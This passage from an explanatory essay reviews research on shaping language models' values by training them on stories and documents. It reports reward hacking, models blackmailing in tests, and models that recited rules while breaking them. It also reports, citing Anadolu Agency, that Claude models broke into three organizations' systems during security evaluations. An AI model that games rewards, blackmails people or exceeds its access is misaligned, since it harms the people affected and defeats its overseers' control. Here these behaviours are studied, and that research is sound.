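They would then ask each copy what the custom is and, in a separate test, have it control a character who sits down last. If the first copy did better than the third, it would have learned the norm from the stories. Only a comparison with the second copy would show whether stories are a good way to teach the norm. The cold looks are necessary because without them the stories would show only what people in the town usually do.

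The third group of stories helps show whether a change in a model's behavior comes from the characters' example. In one experiment in *Story Imprinting*, characters argued for helping either future generations or people alive today. Even training on stories that favored neither side raised the rate at which a model chose the charity for future generations from 16 to 69 percent. Without that comparison, readers could easily have credited the increase to the characters' example.

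Two studies have each run part of the experiment. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested statements alone in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Their documents discussed Claude's supposed tendency to do this but never showed it happening. One small Claude model reward hacked in 4.1 percent of responses before this training, 7.2 percent after training on documents claiming that Claude does it often, and 2.9 percent after training on documents claiming that it never does. *Story Imprinting* used enactment with almost no statement. The two studies used different models, behaviors and tests, so their results cannot replace a direct comparison.

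### An outside test

The most thorough independent check so far is *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* by Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026). They studied documents broadly similar to Anthropic's, added between pretraining and chat training. They credit Chloe Li and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) with first showing that such documents can affect how a model generalizes from later examples. A model spec, like the constitution, is a written description of how a model should behave.

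In one experiment, language models acted as dispatchers who choose a ship for a trading run. One model first read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter with seven rules, and another read documents about dispatchers who go for the highest profit. Both then trained on 8,192 example decisions in which the two approaches led to the same ship, so the examples did not show which approach was right. In new cases where the approaches disagreed, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time.

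This supports the idea behind Anthropic's method, but the effect was easy to undo. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that clearly favored profit, the same model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In conversation, it could still recite the charter, and its answers still expressed a preference for following rules. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of examples, some models quoted the charter in their reasoning and then chose the profitable ship anyway.

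Baines and colleagues also trained models on clear examples of five of the charter's rules, leaving only the documents to cover the other two. Training on the documents raised one model's compliance with those two rules from 19 to 53 percent and another's from 26 to 37 percent. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced every document that showed somebody following the two rules with a description of the same length, so showing a norm in use added something to stating it. This is half of the missing comparison, but the documents that showed the rules in use belonged to a collection that also described the charter, and few if any of them were stories.

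They caution that companies may train their models differently from what is publicly known. Their setting is also an odd one for studying values, since most people don't care which ship gets the job. A principle that fits what a model has already learned about honesty may be harder to remove than an invented rule about trade.

### Other reasons for doubt

Anthropic wrote the constitution, the stories and most of the tests, and trained the models it tested. Researchers in that position can easily adjust their stories until the scores improve, and so tailor the stories to the tests without meaning to. To guard against this, Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, and avoided stories that resembled the tests. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did train on situations like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but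 behaved badly in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used the broader methods.

They also acknowledge that their tests cover only certain kinds of misbehavior. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0 percent on the blackmail test and related tests, but they say this doesn't guarantee how it will behave in other situations. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured security evaluations. Anthropic says it has used its new training methods on every production model since Opus 4.5. Nobody has compared these models with versions trained without those methods, so it is unknown whether the methods made such actions more likely, less likely or neither.

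Models also go through a great deal of training after they are trained on stories. Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) concede in *The Storyteller in the Model*, a review of research on narrative habits in language models, that this makes it hard to attribute a model's later behavior to stories in its pretraining text. Hu and colleagues found that the effects of their documents became much weaker after realistic chat training, and the worst behaviors almost disappeared. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitutional documents kept their lead throughout reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. A harder test would reward behavior that conflicts with the model's principles, such as winning at any cost, and the researchers do not claim that their methods would hold up against that.

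Two studies suggest that such protection has limits. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior can start behaving badly in general, and Tice and colleagues found that their documents about good AI did not prevent this. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws in their tests. They hoped this would keep a model that later learned to cheat from acting like a bad character in other ways, but according to the paper's subtitle, it did not work.

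Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap in their own models. After training on the constitution, a model answered differently when they asked what Claude believes and when they asked what it believes itself. It had learned a good deal about a character called Claude but had not fully adopted that character as its own. The difference in answers persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.
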